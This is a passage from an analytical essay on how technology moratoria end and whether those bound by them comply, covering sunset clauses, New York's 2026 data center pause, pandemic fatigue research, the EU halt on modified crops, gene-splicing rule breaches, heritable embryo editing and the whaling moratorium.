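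The usual argument for an expiry date in a law, often called a sunset clause, is that it forces legislators to look at the law again. The Swiss record is mixed. Parliament used the fourth extension to order new rules for gene-edited plants, which it might not have done without a deadline, but the rules were late and Parliament postponed the deadline. Each expiry date forced a vote, but legislators could extend the ban without reconsidering whether it was needed. The embryo rider expires every year, which leaves even less time for a proper review.

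### A timing test

The public debate at the time bans end can help show whether they ended because people forgot them or because their drawbacks grew. If people forget them, bans should tend to end in years with little public argument about the danger or the ban. If the drawbacks grow, bans should end while people are arguing about prices, jobs, crime or whatever else the ban seems to be making worse.

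The test works badly for bans with no expiry date. Repealing one takes a vote, and a vote creates some argument whatever the reason for the repeal. The public disputes surrounding the repeals in New Orleans, Illinois and Belgium are therefore weak evidence of why those bans ended. Renewable bans are more informative because they can end in a public dispute or lapse quietly.

The table applies the test to the renewable bans described so far that ended without an agreement or a set of rules to replace them:

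| Ban | End | Public argument at the time | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reactors in Switzerland | 2000 | Voters rejected a new moratorium in 2003, 17 years after Chernobyl | Unclear |
| Human cloning in Louisiana | 2003 | National debate, but no known fight over this ban | Possibly forgetting |
| US offshore drilling | 2008 | Intense, about fuel prices | Cost |
| Human cloning in Rhode Island | Apparently 2017 | Apparently very little | Forgetting |
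| Facial recognition in California police body cameras | Due at the end of 2022 | Police lobbying and news about theft | Cost |
| Trade complaints about intellectual property | 2026 | Governments argued, with little public interest | The need for consensus |

The two bans that ended with little notice were state bans on human cloning, in Louisiana and Rhode Island. Few people in either state probably wanted to clone a person, so the lapses probably changed very little, and legislators had no strong reason to prevent them. The endings that drew more attention involved oil companies and police departments, which had a clear interest in the outcome. Bans may therefore lapse through inattention mainly when little depends on them, because when a ban blocks something valuable, someone usually draws attention to it before it expires.

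Concern about modified crops had hardly faded, either, when the EU's halt on approving them ended in 2004. After the Swiss referendum in 2005, Stephens noted that Germany and France had both recently voted to uphold national bans on products they considered unsafe.

However, this test is seriously biased toward the cost view. Newspapers report endings that attract attention, and collections of cases draw on those reports, but a quiet ending may leave almost no trace. The only evidence for the end of Rhode Island's ban is a short note in the state's published laws. Dozens of town and state bans could have ended the same way, and a researcher working from news reports would miss nearly all of them.

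The amount of public debate when a moratorium ends can also mislead in single cases. People argue in public when new evidence about a danger comes out, so a ban that ends amid debate may have ended because of an assessment rather than cost. The issue being debated may also have made people forget the old danger, so it would be better to measure attention to the danger separately from attention to the cost.

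### New York's data centers

People can try the test in advance on New York's ban. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to halt construction of large new data centers, which house the computers that run AI and other online services. The halt is to last a year. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reported that the legislature had already passed a bill for a one-year moratorium, but the governor chose to act on her own.

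Hochul's executive order pauses environmental permits for "hyperscale" projects, the largest kind, according to Law360's *NY Gov. Signs Data Center Moratorium Executive Order*. State officials are supposed to use the time to write guidelines that protect residents and the environment. Hochul said that data centers threatened to raise electricity bills and use up natural resources. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes her as saying that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill".

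New York's data center moratorium is a risk-management moratorium that began when public concern was high. Opponents of data centers had been speaking up at local meetings and in state capitols around the country, according to *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium* (Brown, 2026). The moratorium also had visible costs from the first day. *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (Bisnow, 2026) put the value of the halted projects at $10 billion, and business groups immediately warned that the pause could hurt the state, according to *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (Hughes and Chayes, 2026).

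The order is due to expire by mid-July 2027. It could end earlier, since Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) describes a halt of "up to a year". A governor could presumably extend it with another executive order, which would take far less work than getting a bill through both houses. The ban may therefore need little support to continue, but it depends heavily on the governor's judgment of the politics.

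If bans end because attention fades, coverage should drop well before the deadline, and the halt should expire with the guidelines unfinished and few people noticing. If they end because of their cost, developers and business groups should be pressing hard in the spring of 2027 for permits to resume, and the argument should still be in the news when they do. If the halt serves the purpose Hochul gave for it, the guidelines will be ready and new projects will have to meet them.

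Judging by the older moratoria that ended early, New York's will most likely end with rules. If the rules aren't ready in time, the state could ask for another year, as Switzerland did. A quiet expiry with no rules would most support the fading-attention view, but none of the quiet endings so far involved an industry with $10 billion of projects waiting.

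## Whether people tire of precautions they once supported

People can tire of a precaution while still believing the danger is real. Unlike forgetting, this fatigue could end a ban even while the danger was all over the news. But people use "fatigue" to mean at least three things. The public may become less willing to put up with the burdens of a precaution. Campaigners may run out of money and volunteers. Negotiators may wear each other down until both sides accept terms they used to reject.

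Researchers have measured fatigue among the public, mostly during the Covid-19 pandemic, though they disagree about how much it changed behavior. People mostly assume fatigue among campaigners and negotiators after a campaign has gone quiet or a long dispute has ended in a deal.

| Who tires | What would show it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| The public | People comply less while the danger, the rules and the price stay the same | They think the danger has shrunk, or can't afford to comply |
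| Campaigners | Money, staff and volunteers dwindle before the group has reached its goal | The group has won, or its donors have found a more urgent cause |
| Negotiators | Both sides give ground without new evidence or outside pressure | One side got a better offer, or somebody changed the voting rules |

### Pandemic precautions

Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours*, combined surveys of 238,797 people in 14 countries with phone-location data from 124 countries. They covered March to December 2020, before vaccination began. Governments kept loosening and tightening their rules during those months, so a simple drop in social distancing would prove little. The researchers therefore estimated how behavior changed over time after allowing for how strict the rules were. In simplified form, their model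 was:

adherence = a + b × strictness + c × t + d × t²

Here t is the time since a country's first compulsory measure. If people tired at a steady rate, c would be negative and d would be zero. If c is negative and d is positive, adherence falls more and more slowly and may eventually recover.

Distancing followed the second pattern. Five to six months after the first measure, people's scores for avoiding gatherings had dropped by 0.68 points on a five-point scale, and their scores for avoiding going out had dropped by 0.54. Both then recovered slightly. Mask wearing rose by 0.73 points over the same period and by 0.99 points after seven to eight months. Masks are cheap and people get used to wearing them, whereas people who stay home keep missing things they would otherwise do.

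Fatigue could explain that difference, but so could other causes. If people had gone back to work because they ran out of money, distancing should have declined most in poor countries. Yet visits to shops and leisure sites, measured against the first month of rules, rose by 21.5 percentage points in high-income countries and only 14.7 in low-income ones. People may also have decided that the virus was less dangerous, but the drop in distancing shrank only from 15 to 12 percent when the researchers allowed for trends in deaths, weather and online searches about Covid. They had no good data on enforcement and never asked people how tired they were, so they call fatigue one plausible cause among several.

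Distancing also declined less in countries where people generally trust strangers. After six to seven months, shopping and leisure visits had risen about 15 points more in low-trust countries than in high-trust ones. Trust in government made no clear difference. The gap may be partly because high-trust countries distanced less to begin with, but Petherick and colleagues suggest that people keep up a shared precaution only if they expect others to do the same.

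Some psychologists rejected the idea that people had tired of the rules. In January 2021 Reicher and Drury argued in *Pandemic fatigue?* that the British public had been remarkably resilient. About 90 percent or more said they followed the rules on hygiene, spacing and masks most of the time, and 85 percent supported the new lockdown that month. Compliance was low only among people who were supposed to isolate because they or a contact had the virus, and an estimated 18 percent of them did so. Isolating takes savings, space and someone to do the shopping, and during the first lockdown the poorest people were a third as likely to isolate as the richest, although they were just as motivated. In New York, where the city offered money, hotel rooms and pet care, compliance with isolation reached 95 percent.

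Both accounts can be true. The average distancing score started at about 4.2 out of 5, so a 15 percent drop left it at about 3.6, and people were still keeping away from others much of the time. The studies also measured different things. Someone can stand two meters from everyone in a shop and still be going out more than before. Reicher and Drury are convincing about isolation, but they don't explain why distancing declined in both rich and poor countries.

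They also warned that officials use the idea of fatigue to justify delaying or relaxing restrictions. By their account, people in Britain cited it as a reason to delay restrictions in March 2020, to put off a short lockdown that October and to relax the rules at Christmas. Someone who wants to end a ban can use the same argument, which is easy to believe because the news covers people who break rules rather than those who follow them.

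Later, *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* measured tiredness directly in surveys of 34,582 people in Denmark and Germany. Those who felt more weary and unmotivated also reported following the advice less. In an online experiment with 1,584 people, making participants feel more demotivated reduced their intention to comply. The feeling is therefore real and probably affects behavior, though the experiment measured stated intentions rather than actions.

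Fatigue with pandemic precautions evidently didn't cause a general collapse in support or adherence, at least in the Netherlands. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* followed 20,475 people there from December 2020 to March 2022. Adherence was mostly stable, while support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of the rules. If people had simply been tiring of the measures, their support should not have tracked the severity of the pandemic.

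The announced length of a restriction may also affect public support for it. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a German experiment in which acceptance of a lockdown depended mostly on how long it would last and little on how many activities it covered. This is a reason to keep a moratorium's first term short, though a short term also means an early vote on renewal.

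### Flood insurance

Americans have to renew flood insurance every year, so it resembles a renewable ban more closely than social distancing does. Standard home insurance doesn't cover floods. The federal government sets the price of a separate policy, and a house's past floods don't raise it.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used federal records of flood insurance policies and of 643 major floods. After a flood, the share of people with flood insurance in the affected communities rose by up to 9 percent, then fell steadily. After nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same rise and fall followed if another flood came.

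This looks more like forgetting than fatigue. Insurance also became more common in places that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded area. The increase there was about a third as large and lasted six years. Local stations in those markets ran three times as many stories about flooding. People who had only watched a flood on the news hadn't been through anything that would tire them. Some of the decline may come from residents moving away and newcomers who never saw the flood replacing them, rather than from anyone changing their mind. Gallagher found that insurance returned to its old level faster in communities with growing populations. Legislatures have turnover too, and members who remember why a ban was passed eventually leave.

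Part of the decline apparently comes from insurance requirements expiring. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, studied New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Inside the official flood zone, the increase in insurance disappeared after three years. The government had required people who took disaster aid to hold insurance for three years, and many apparently dropped it when the requirement ended. Just outside the zone, where policies were cheaper and many owners had probably never expected a flood, the increase lasted about a decade.

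The requirement can't be the whole explanation, though. In parts of the country where insurance is voluntary, a declared flood disaster raises take-up by about 7 percent the next year, but the effect is gone after five years. Less burdensome precautions do seem to last longer, since the New Yorkers with inexpensive policies kept them, much as people kept wearing masks.

Gallagher mentions selling policies that run for several years or renew automatically as a possible remedy, so that people stay insured after the memory fades. A standing ban similarly stays in force without anyone having to renew it.

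### From private habits to bans

Most technology bans require no effort from the general public. People have to decide many times a day whether to keep their distance, and once a year whether to insure their house, but a voter in Hamburg or Ohio does nothing to uphold the ban on mining in Antarctica. That voter has no effort to tire of, so the pandemic studies probably overstate how quickly the public would turn against a typical ban. Bans that raise household bills are different, as Germany's nuclear phase-out was for people who blamed it for expensive electricity. But prices had risen, so their anger may have been about the higher bills and isn't good evidence of fatigue.

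The people most likely to tire of a moratorium are those it stops from working. A laboratory may lose grants, students and its lead over rivals, and these losses build up over time, as the burdens of social distancing do. One 60-day pause by flu researchers stretched to a year. Some of them may well have tired of it by then, but the group gave new guidelines as its reason for resuming, and nobody measured whether the researchers' support for the pause had declined.

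The finding about trust may apply to moratoria better than the rest. A scientist or company that expects competitors to cheat has less reason to keep holding back, just as distancing declined faster in countries where people didn't trust strangers. But far fewer parties have to comply with a moratorium. Most of the protection remains if distancing drops by 15 percent among millions of people, whereas one laboratory out of six resuming a dangerous experiment could cause the accident the ban was meant to prevent. A government can also inspect six laboratories, which it could never do with millions of homes.

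### Campaigns that run out of money and people

Sociologists have studied how movements survive after the public loses interest. Verta Taylor's best-known study of this, published in 1989, covers the American women's movement from 1945 to the 1960s, when it had little support. The National Woman's Party, a small and aging group, kept lobbying for an equal rights amendment. Taylor argued that the party passed on goals, tactics and contacts to the much larger movement that followed. She called the quiet years in between "abeyance".

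Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward had much less faith in organizations. Writing in 1977 about movements of poor Americans, they argued that poor people won concessions through disruption, such as strikes and riots, and that leaders who turned to building permanent organizations wasted the short time in which disruption was possible.

The two arguments may apply to bans at different times. Disruption can help to win a ban, as street protests did with the American moratorium on fetal research in 1974. But defending a ban is mostly dull work that crowds do badly, such as reading budget bills and turning up when a renewal is due. Greenpeace campaigned against radioactive dumping for 15 years, and the Southern Baptists' policy office still checks each year's budget for the embryo rider. These examples support Taylor's view that a few committed people can keep an issue alive through years of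 public indifference.

These examples also come from groups that survived. If the only group defending a ban had closed, there might have been nobody left to issue a press release when the ban lapsed. That could have happened with the state cloning bans in Louisiana and Rhode Island, but there is no evidence either way. Nobody seems to have tracked the yearly budgets, staff and membership of the groups behind technology bans, including the groups that folded, so the claim that bans end because campaigners burn out is a guess.

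Counting protests wouldn't settle whether people have tired of a ban either, since they often stop marching because they have won. A better test would be whether campaigners can still mobilize when someone threatens the ban.

### Europe's halt on modified crops

European opponents of genetically modified crops were well organized before most shoppers had heard of the crops. Environmental groups had been campaigning against the release of modified organisms since the 1980s. By the time companies began selling the crops widely in the late 1990s, mad cow disease had damaged trust in the food industry. Majorities in several countries disapproved of the technology, and vandals repeatedly wrecked field trials.

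Under a law of 1990, approving a new crop could require a vote of national ministers in the EU's Council. Herzog and Parson count twelve governments behind the halt of June 1999, but they were not all equally committed. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for tracing and labeling modified products. The other seven promised only to be very cautious. Five were enough. Each country had a number of votes that depended roughly on its size, and approval needed 62 of the 87, so any group with 26 could prevent it:

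10 (France) + 10 (Italy) + 5 (Greece) + 3 (Denmark) + 2 (Luxembourg) = 30

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export modified crops, took the EU to the World Trade Organization. The EU replied that there had never been a moratorium, only "the reasonable attitude of a prudent government" facing scientific uncertainty. In 2006 a WTO panel found that a de facto moratorium had run from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delay, though it did not rule on whether the crops were safe.

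By then approvals had resumed. The EU had passed new rules in 2001 and 2003, including the tracing and labeling rules that the blocking governments had asked for. When the first application came up in spring 2004, ministers deadlocked again, and the decision passed to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which approved the application.

The dispute then moved to the member states. The 1990 law let a country block an approved crop on its own territory if it could give a justifiable safety reason, and several did. Nine countries were still blocking cultivation in 2013. Late in 2014, governments and the European Parliament moved toward a compromise that would accept national bans in exchange for easier approvals at EU level. It became law in 2015 and let countries refuse a crop for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Within months, 17 countries and regions of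 two others had opted out. The EU imports a lot of modified animal feed, but its farmers grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, and very little of it.

### Did exhaustion make the compromise possible?

Herzog and Parson suggest that the moratorium may have eased the dispute by exhausting both sides. As signs of this, they note that violence against modified crops declined afterwards and that both sides denounced the 2014 compromise, which might mean that it required concessions from both.

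It helps to work out what exhaustion would involve. Suppose winning the whole dispute is worth V to one side, the chance that the other side gives up in the coming year is h, and another year of fighting costs c. Carrying on is worthwhile if:

h × V > c

If V is 100 and h is 5 percent, the side will fight on as long as c, the burden of another year of fighting, is below 5. The years it has already spent fighting don't appear in the formula, so a long dispute doesn't by itself make anyone give up. Exhaustion means that c has risen, because money is short or people can't face another round. A side will also stop if it comes to care less about winning, loses hope that the other side will give way, or gets offered a deal better than carrying on.

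The opt-outs let governments that opposed the crops keep them out of their countries' fields without having to defend a safety claim, while governments that wanted the crops could grow them. Neither side had to give up much at home, so both could have accepted the compromise without fatigue.

The resumption of approvals in 2004 is even weaker evidence of exhaustion. The blocking governments had named a condition for ending the halt, and the EU had largely met it. The trade complaint was also putting pressure on the Commission. Ministers were still split when the first application reached them, which suggests that neither side had tired of the dispute.

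The biotechnology companies may be a better example of fatigue. In 2012 the German firm BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States, citing the lack of acceptance in much of Europe. In 2013 Monsanto said it would withdraw most of its pending applications to grow modified crops in the EU. Both gave up on a market that had resisted them for more than a decade, which could count as fatigue. But only one side of the dispute gave up, and it did so eight or nine years after the moratorium had ended. Leaving may also have been an ordinary business decision, since other countries were eager to buy.

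The moratorium on whaling has lasted much longer than the halt on modified crops, yet Herzog and Parson note that violent confrontations over whaling were still going on in 2016, thirty years after the moratorium took effect. If a long stalemate reliably exhausted people, the conflict over whaling should have calmed down well before the one over modified crops did.

### The argument over gene editing

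Both sides still had plenty of energy for the dispute over gene editing. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law on genetically modified organisms also covered plants made with newer methods such as gene editing. According to the European Commission, governments asked in 2019 for a study of the problem, and the Commission proposed looser rules in July 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted them on June 17, 2026.

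The EU law *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and they are exempt from the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms once officials confirm that they qualify. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and stay under those rules, as does any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the change. The rules also still apply to crops with genes from species they could not breed with, which were at the center of the dispute in 1999, and the law states that there is no sign those rules need changing.

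The law narrows the restrictions, and the official reasons for doing so have little to do with fatigue. It cites evidence that many edited plants are as safe as conventional ones, and that laboratories often can't tell the two apart. It also refers to European competitiveness and to crops that could cope with drought and disease.

Neither side had lost interest. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 farming and food organizations welcomed the law after more than eight years of negotiations. A statement from the day of the vote, in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), accused Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. Some of the argument had shifted to patents. Companies can patent the new plants, and the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026)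 promises safeguards to keep seeds affordable for farmers.

The law came into force on July 16, 2026, but edited plants remain under the old rules until July 17, 2028. The European Commission still has to write the detailed procedures for deciding which plants belong in category 1. It asked the public for comments on them in September and scheduled a conference in Brussels for December 3, so opponents still have more than a year and a half to influence how much the exemption will cover.

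## Whether those bound by a ban obey it

A ban can win every legislative vote and still fail because the people it binds ignore it. Legislators have little control over violations, since they happen in laboratories, on ships and at test sites. Violations are also hard to measure because people who break a ban usually try to hide it.

### Why people comply

One way to think about obedience is as a calculation. Someone has reason to break a ban if:

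G > p × L + M

Here G is what they would gain by breaking the ban, p is the chance that they get caught, L is what they would lose if caught, and M is their own reluctance, whether from conscience or from fear of the danger. Suppose a scientist would gain 100 units from a forbidden experiment and lose 400 if caught. If the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, the expected loss is 80, so the scientist will obey only if reluctance adds at least 20. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected loss is 200, and the scientist will obey even without any reluctance.

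A ban on a visible activity is easier to maintain because violators are more likely to be caught. Sanctions deter only those who would lose a lot if caught. Losing government grants can end a university researcher's career, but it doesn't threaten a company that never had any.

The number of people bound matters too. If each of n people has a chance b of breaking the ban in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them does is:

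1 − (1 − b)^n

If b is 1 percent, the result is about 5 percent for five laboratories and more than 99 percent for 500.

People are also more willing to obey a ban if they expect others to do the same, as with social distancing. A scientist who waits while a rival publishes permanently loses the credit. People must be able to understand the rules too, because unclear ones cause honest mistakes and give those who break them on purpose a good excuse.

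### The gene-splicing rules

Biologists seem to have complied closely with the 1974–75 halt on some gene-splicing experiments. No law or funding rule backed it, yet Cook-Deegan reports no known violation. Conditions favored compliance, since the halt was narrow, lasted about seven months and affected a new technique that few laboratories had mastered. Cook-Deegan thinks biologists complied at first out of real concern, and soon also because they saw that a breach could destroy public trust and threaten their research. But nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret breach might never have been discovered.

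The first known breach came within a year of the NIH guidelines of June 1976. The guidelines allowed researchers to use a vector, a piece of DNA that carries a foreign gene into bacteria, only after the NIH director had certified it. In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved a new vector, pBR322, but wanted more safety data before certification. Herbert Boyer, whose laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, had designed the vector, phoned a colleague with the news. The colleague phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich apparently thought approval was enough and used pBR322 to clone the gene for rat insulin. Peter Seeburg, another researcher at the university, used it to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

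The misunderstanding explains how the breach began but perhaps not how long it lasted. In one passage Cook-Deegan writes that Ullrich had known since a laboratory meeting on February 4 that the vector was not certified. In another he dates the discovery to March 1, when an NIH official told the laboratory's director. Around then Ullrich confirmed that the cloning had worked, and on March 19 he destroyed the bacteria. NIH certified an inferior vector in April, and Ullrich repeated the work with it. In May the laboratory's directors announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene without mentioning the breach.

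The forbidden vector turned out to be the safer of the two, and NIH certified it in July. The public learned of the breach only on September 30, when the journal Science reported it. Senate hearings followed, but investigations by the university and NIH ended without further action. In 1995 a federal judge in a patent case found facts that those investigations had missed.

Two of the conditions for compliance were missing at UCSF. The rule was confusing, and officials often relayed even formal decisions by phone because the NIH office in charge was, by its own admission, "desperately understaffed". The reward for speed was enormous. Groups at Harvard and at City of Hope, a California hospital, were seeking the same gene, and the scientists competed day by day while the NIH committee met once a quarter.

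Soon after the Science report, an environmental group found that NIH had no signed safety agreement on file for the gene-splicing experiments of Charles Thomas at Harvard. The allegation made national news and reached a Senate hearing. NIH put the gene-splicing part of Thomas's grants on hold for five months, until investigators concluded that the laboratory had followed the guidelines. The problem was paperwork, including an agreement that nobody had forwarded to NIH. Separately, Thomas had misled Harvard's safety committee to hurry its approval of the laboratory.

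Thomas openly dismissed the dangers of gene splicing, so M in the formula must have been close to zero. Yet researchers in the laboratory agreed that Thomas had always followed the rules. People can evidently obey a precaution without believing in the danger, at least if they depend on grants and their colleagues are watching.

Martin Cline's breach was deliberate. In May 1979 Cline, the head of hematology at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), asked its review board, which protects research subjects, to allow gene therapy for inherited blood disorders. Four outside experts judged the experiment premature. In July 1980, before the board had decided, Cline went abroad and treated two young women with thalassemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. He removed cells from each patient, exposed them to DNA, irradiated some of the patient's bone marrow and returned the cells. Cline had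 promised the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he used it anyway. The UCLA board rejected the proposal the day after the treatment in Italy.

Rumors spread among blood specialists within months. An ethicist at NIH phoned Cline, who denied everything, but the Los Angeles Times broke the story in October. Cline resigned as department head and lost several grants. For three years, he also had to attach the investigation's report to any application for NIH money or for approval to do gene splicing or research on patients. Cook-Deegan thinks the punishment was fair because, if Cline wanted fame, the punishment did the most damage to what he valued. The two patients lived for more than a decade, thanks to other treatments.

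Cook-Deegan concludes that research moratoria "work well in general but may be violated by isolated individuals", and adds that biologists would probably have broken the gene-splicing rules more often if they had been more burdensome or less flexible. That seems plausible, but NIH relaxed its rules too early for the claim to be tested.

Researchers have also mostly obeyed the ban on federal money for embryo research. In 1997 Cook-Deegan knew of one possible breach, by a researcher whose private work overlapped with a federally funded project. NIH had stopped that researcher's funding. But this ban was easy to obey, because anyone who disliked it could do the same experiments with private money.

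### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that a child is born with the change and can pass it on. It became practical with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA that biologists developed in 2012. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to try heritable editing in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society about the proposed use. Many countries already had laws against it, but the summit's statement bound nobody. Herzog and Parson left heritable editing out of their twelve cases because nobody had enacted a moratorium on it.

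In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, but according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), there is no proof that he succeeded.

Hardly any of the conditions for compliance were in place. Thousands of fertility clinics have most of the necessary equipment, and an edited embryo looks like any other. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited this use of embryos but set no clear penalty. The possible reward was fame, and He Jiankui did become famous, though not in the way he intended. In Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025), the gene-editing expert Kiran Musunuru calls the affair "the biggest medical story of the century so far".

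Some American scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy and disapproved, but none told the public. Peer pressure is much weaker if colleagues keep their objections private. In 1971, peer pressure stopped a worrying gene-splicing experiment after another biologist phoned to object, and scientists published their wider worries in 1973 and 1974.

The Chinese government charged He Jiankui with "illegal medical practices", and he served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. The court also fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, and convicted two colleagues. In 2021 China made implanting an edited human embryo a specific crime.

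The scandal led to calls for a formal moratorium. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, who had led the call for the gene-splicing halt, proposed one in the journal Nature. Governments would pledge to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Each could then decide for itself, but only after giving public notice and holding a debate. Other leading scientists preferred strict standards to a moratorium. In May 2025 three organizations of gene and cell therapy specialists asked for a ten-year moratorium. Governments have not agreed to either proposal.

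No further births from edited embryos have come to light since He Jiankui's experiment. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced plans for a similar experiment, but backed off after the health ministry called the idea premature. He Jiankui's prison sentence may have discouraged others. But few people have much to gain from heritable editing yet, so restraint is easy. Wits University reports that many couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can already avoid it by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. All of a couple's embryos would inherit the disease only in very rare cases.

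In 2025 the challenge came from companies that announced their intentions. In August, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that the company that became Manhattan Genomics wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". Preventive and Bootstrap Bio were also interested in embryo editing. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) noted in November that neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had said which diseases it would target.

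Two of the three companies soon closed, for reasons that had little to do with obeying the ban. Bootstrap Bio stopped operating in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026 because of "co-founder conflict", according to a post by Tie quoted in Undark (2026). A news report on the closures, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, also mentions money problems. Tie immediately started another company, Origin Genomics. By September it was testing its technique on cells, and *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that it hoped to prove that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

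None of these companies is known to have broken the law, but two seem to have looked for ways around it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* cites a Bloomberg report that Bootstrap Bio might hold trials in Honduras, outside American rules. Cline had gone abroad for much the same reason. Origin Genomics promised at its launch to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. But the Center's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way past the federal prohibition. These laws let some patients use unapproved drugs, but usually only drugs that have passed a first trial in people, so the laws probably wouldn't cover edited embryos.

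The American ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo depends partly on a yearly rider in the Food and Drug Administration's budget, which since late 2015 has kept the agency from considering applications for such trials. Nobody can lawfully run one without the agency's permission. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration, which favors deregulation and fertility treatment, might loosen the rules. As of September 2026 the practice was still illegal.

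South Africa shows that a rule can be unclear even to specialists. Its national council on research ethics included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, then withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient groups objected. The council says the guidelines never authorized heritable editing as a treatment. Lawyers still disagree about whether a law against reproductive cloning also covers editing, and a national meeting in October 2026 ended without a decision. According to Wits University, no country has a law that explicitly permits heritable editing. But a researcher looking for a permissive country needs only one where the prohibition is uncertain or carries no penalty.

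*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reports that two American ethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, want scientific and ethical standards backed by credible international oversight. This would address the problem of trials moving abroad, but governments would have to give up some control over their own fertility clinics, which they have so far shown little interest in doing.

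### Commercial whaling

The treaty behind the moratorium on commercial whaling lets countries opt out. The moratorium should otherwise be easy to enforce, because it binds governments, only a few countries hunt whales, and whaling ships are large and have to land their catch somewhere.

Fifteen whaling nations set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to limit catches. Members can change the limits by a three-quarters majority, but a country that objects within ninety days is exempt from the change. Through the 1960s the commission ignored its own scientists and set the limits too high. Soviet fleets exceeded even those limits and falsified their records, leaving out about 180,000 whales over several decades. The cheating largely stopped after foreign observers began sailing with the fleets in 1972, which is good evidence that monitoring improves compliance.

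Countries opposed to whaling then joined the commission in large numbers. In 1982 they won a vote, by 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986. They got 78 percent of the votes cast, just over the three-quarters they needed. Most countries that voted for the ban had no whaling to give up, whereas the gene-splicing halt came from the people who would have to stop work.

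Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Peru objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling, so it didn't bind them. Peru later withdrew its objection, and the Soviet Union stopped commercial whaling in 1987 without withdrawing its own. Japan also gave in, after the United States threatened to cut Japan's share of the fish in American waters, which was worth far more than whale meat. But the United States soon ended Japanese fishing there anyway, to make room for American boats, so it could no longer use that threat.

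Japan kept whaling under an exception for scientific research, although it sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic program was not genuinely for research. Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic for one season, then resumed with a smaller program. In September 2018 the International Whaling Commission rejected a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling. Japan left the commission the following year and has hunted whales commercially in its own waters since July 2019.

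Norway had objected to the whaling moratorium, which allowed it to resume commercial whaling in 1993. The United States declared that Norway was undermining the moratorium but imposed no trade sanctions. Iceland had not objected in time, so it left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation to the moratorium. Herzog and Parson note that other countries dispute whether the reservation was legal.

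The figures below are approximate and leave out the subsistence hunts that the commission permits:

| Period | Whales killed per year |
|---|---|
| Early 1960s | More than 60,000 |
| Early 1980s | More than 10,000 |
| Around 1990 | A few hundred |
| Mid-2000s | About 1,900 |
| 2023 | About 800 |

The whale catch is now more than 90 percent lower than it was just before the moratorium. Obedience explains only part of that drop, because the catch had already fallen by about 80 percent in the two decades before the ban, as whales became scarce and the commission tightened its limits. Demand for whale meat is also weak, and Norwegian whalers usually catch far fewer whales than their government allows.

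Almost none of the whaling since 1986 has been openly illegal. The countries that most wanted to continue used an objection, an exception, a reservation or the right to leave. These options make the moratorium look weaker than it is, since even the countries that opted out kill far fewer whales than before. Japan killed fewer after leaving the commission, because it gave up its Antarctic hunt at the same time. Without these options, Japan and Norway might never have joined a commission where other members could outvote them, or might have defied it openly.

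### Nuclear tests

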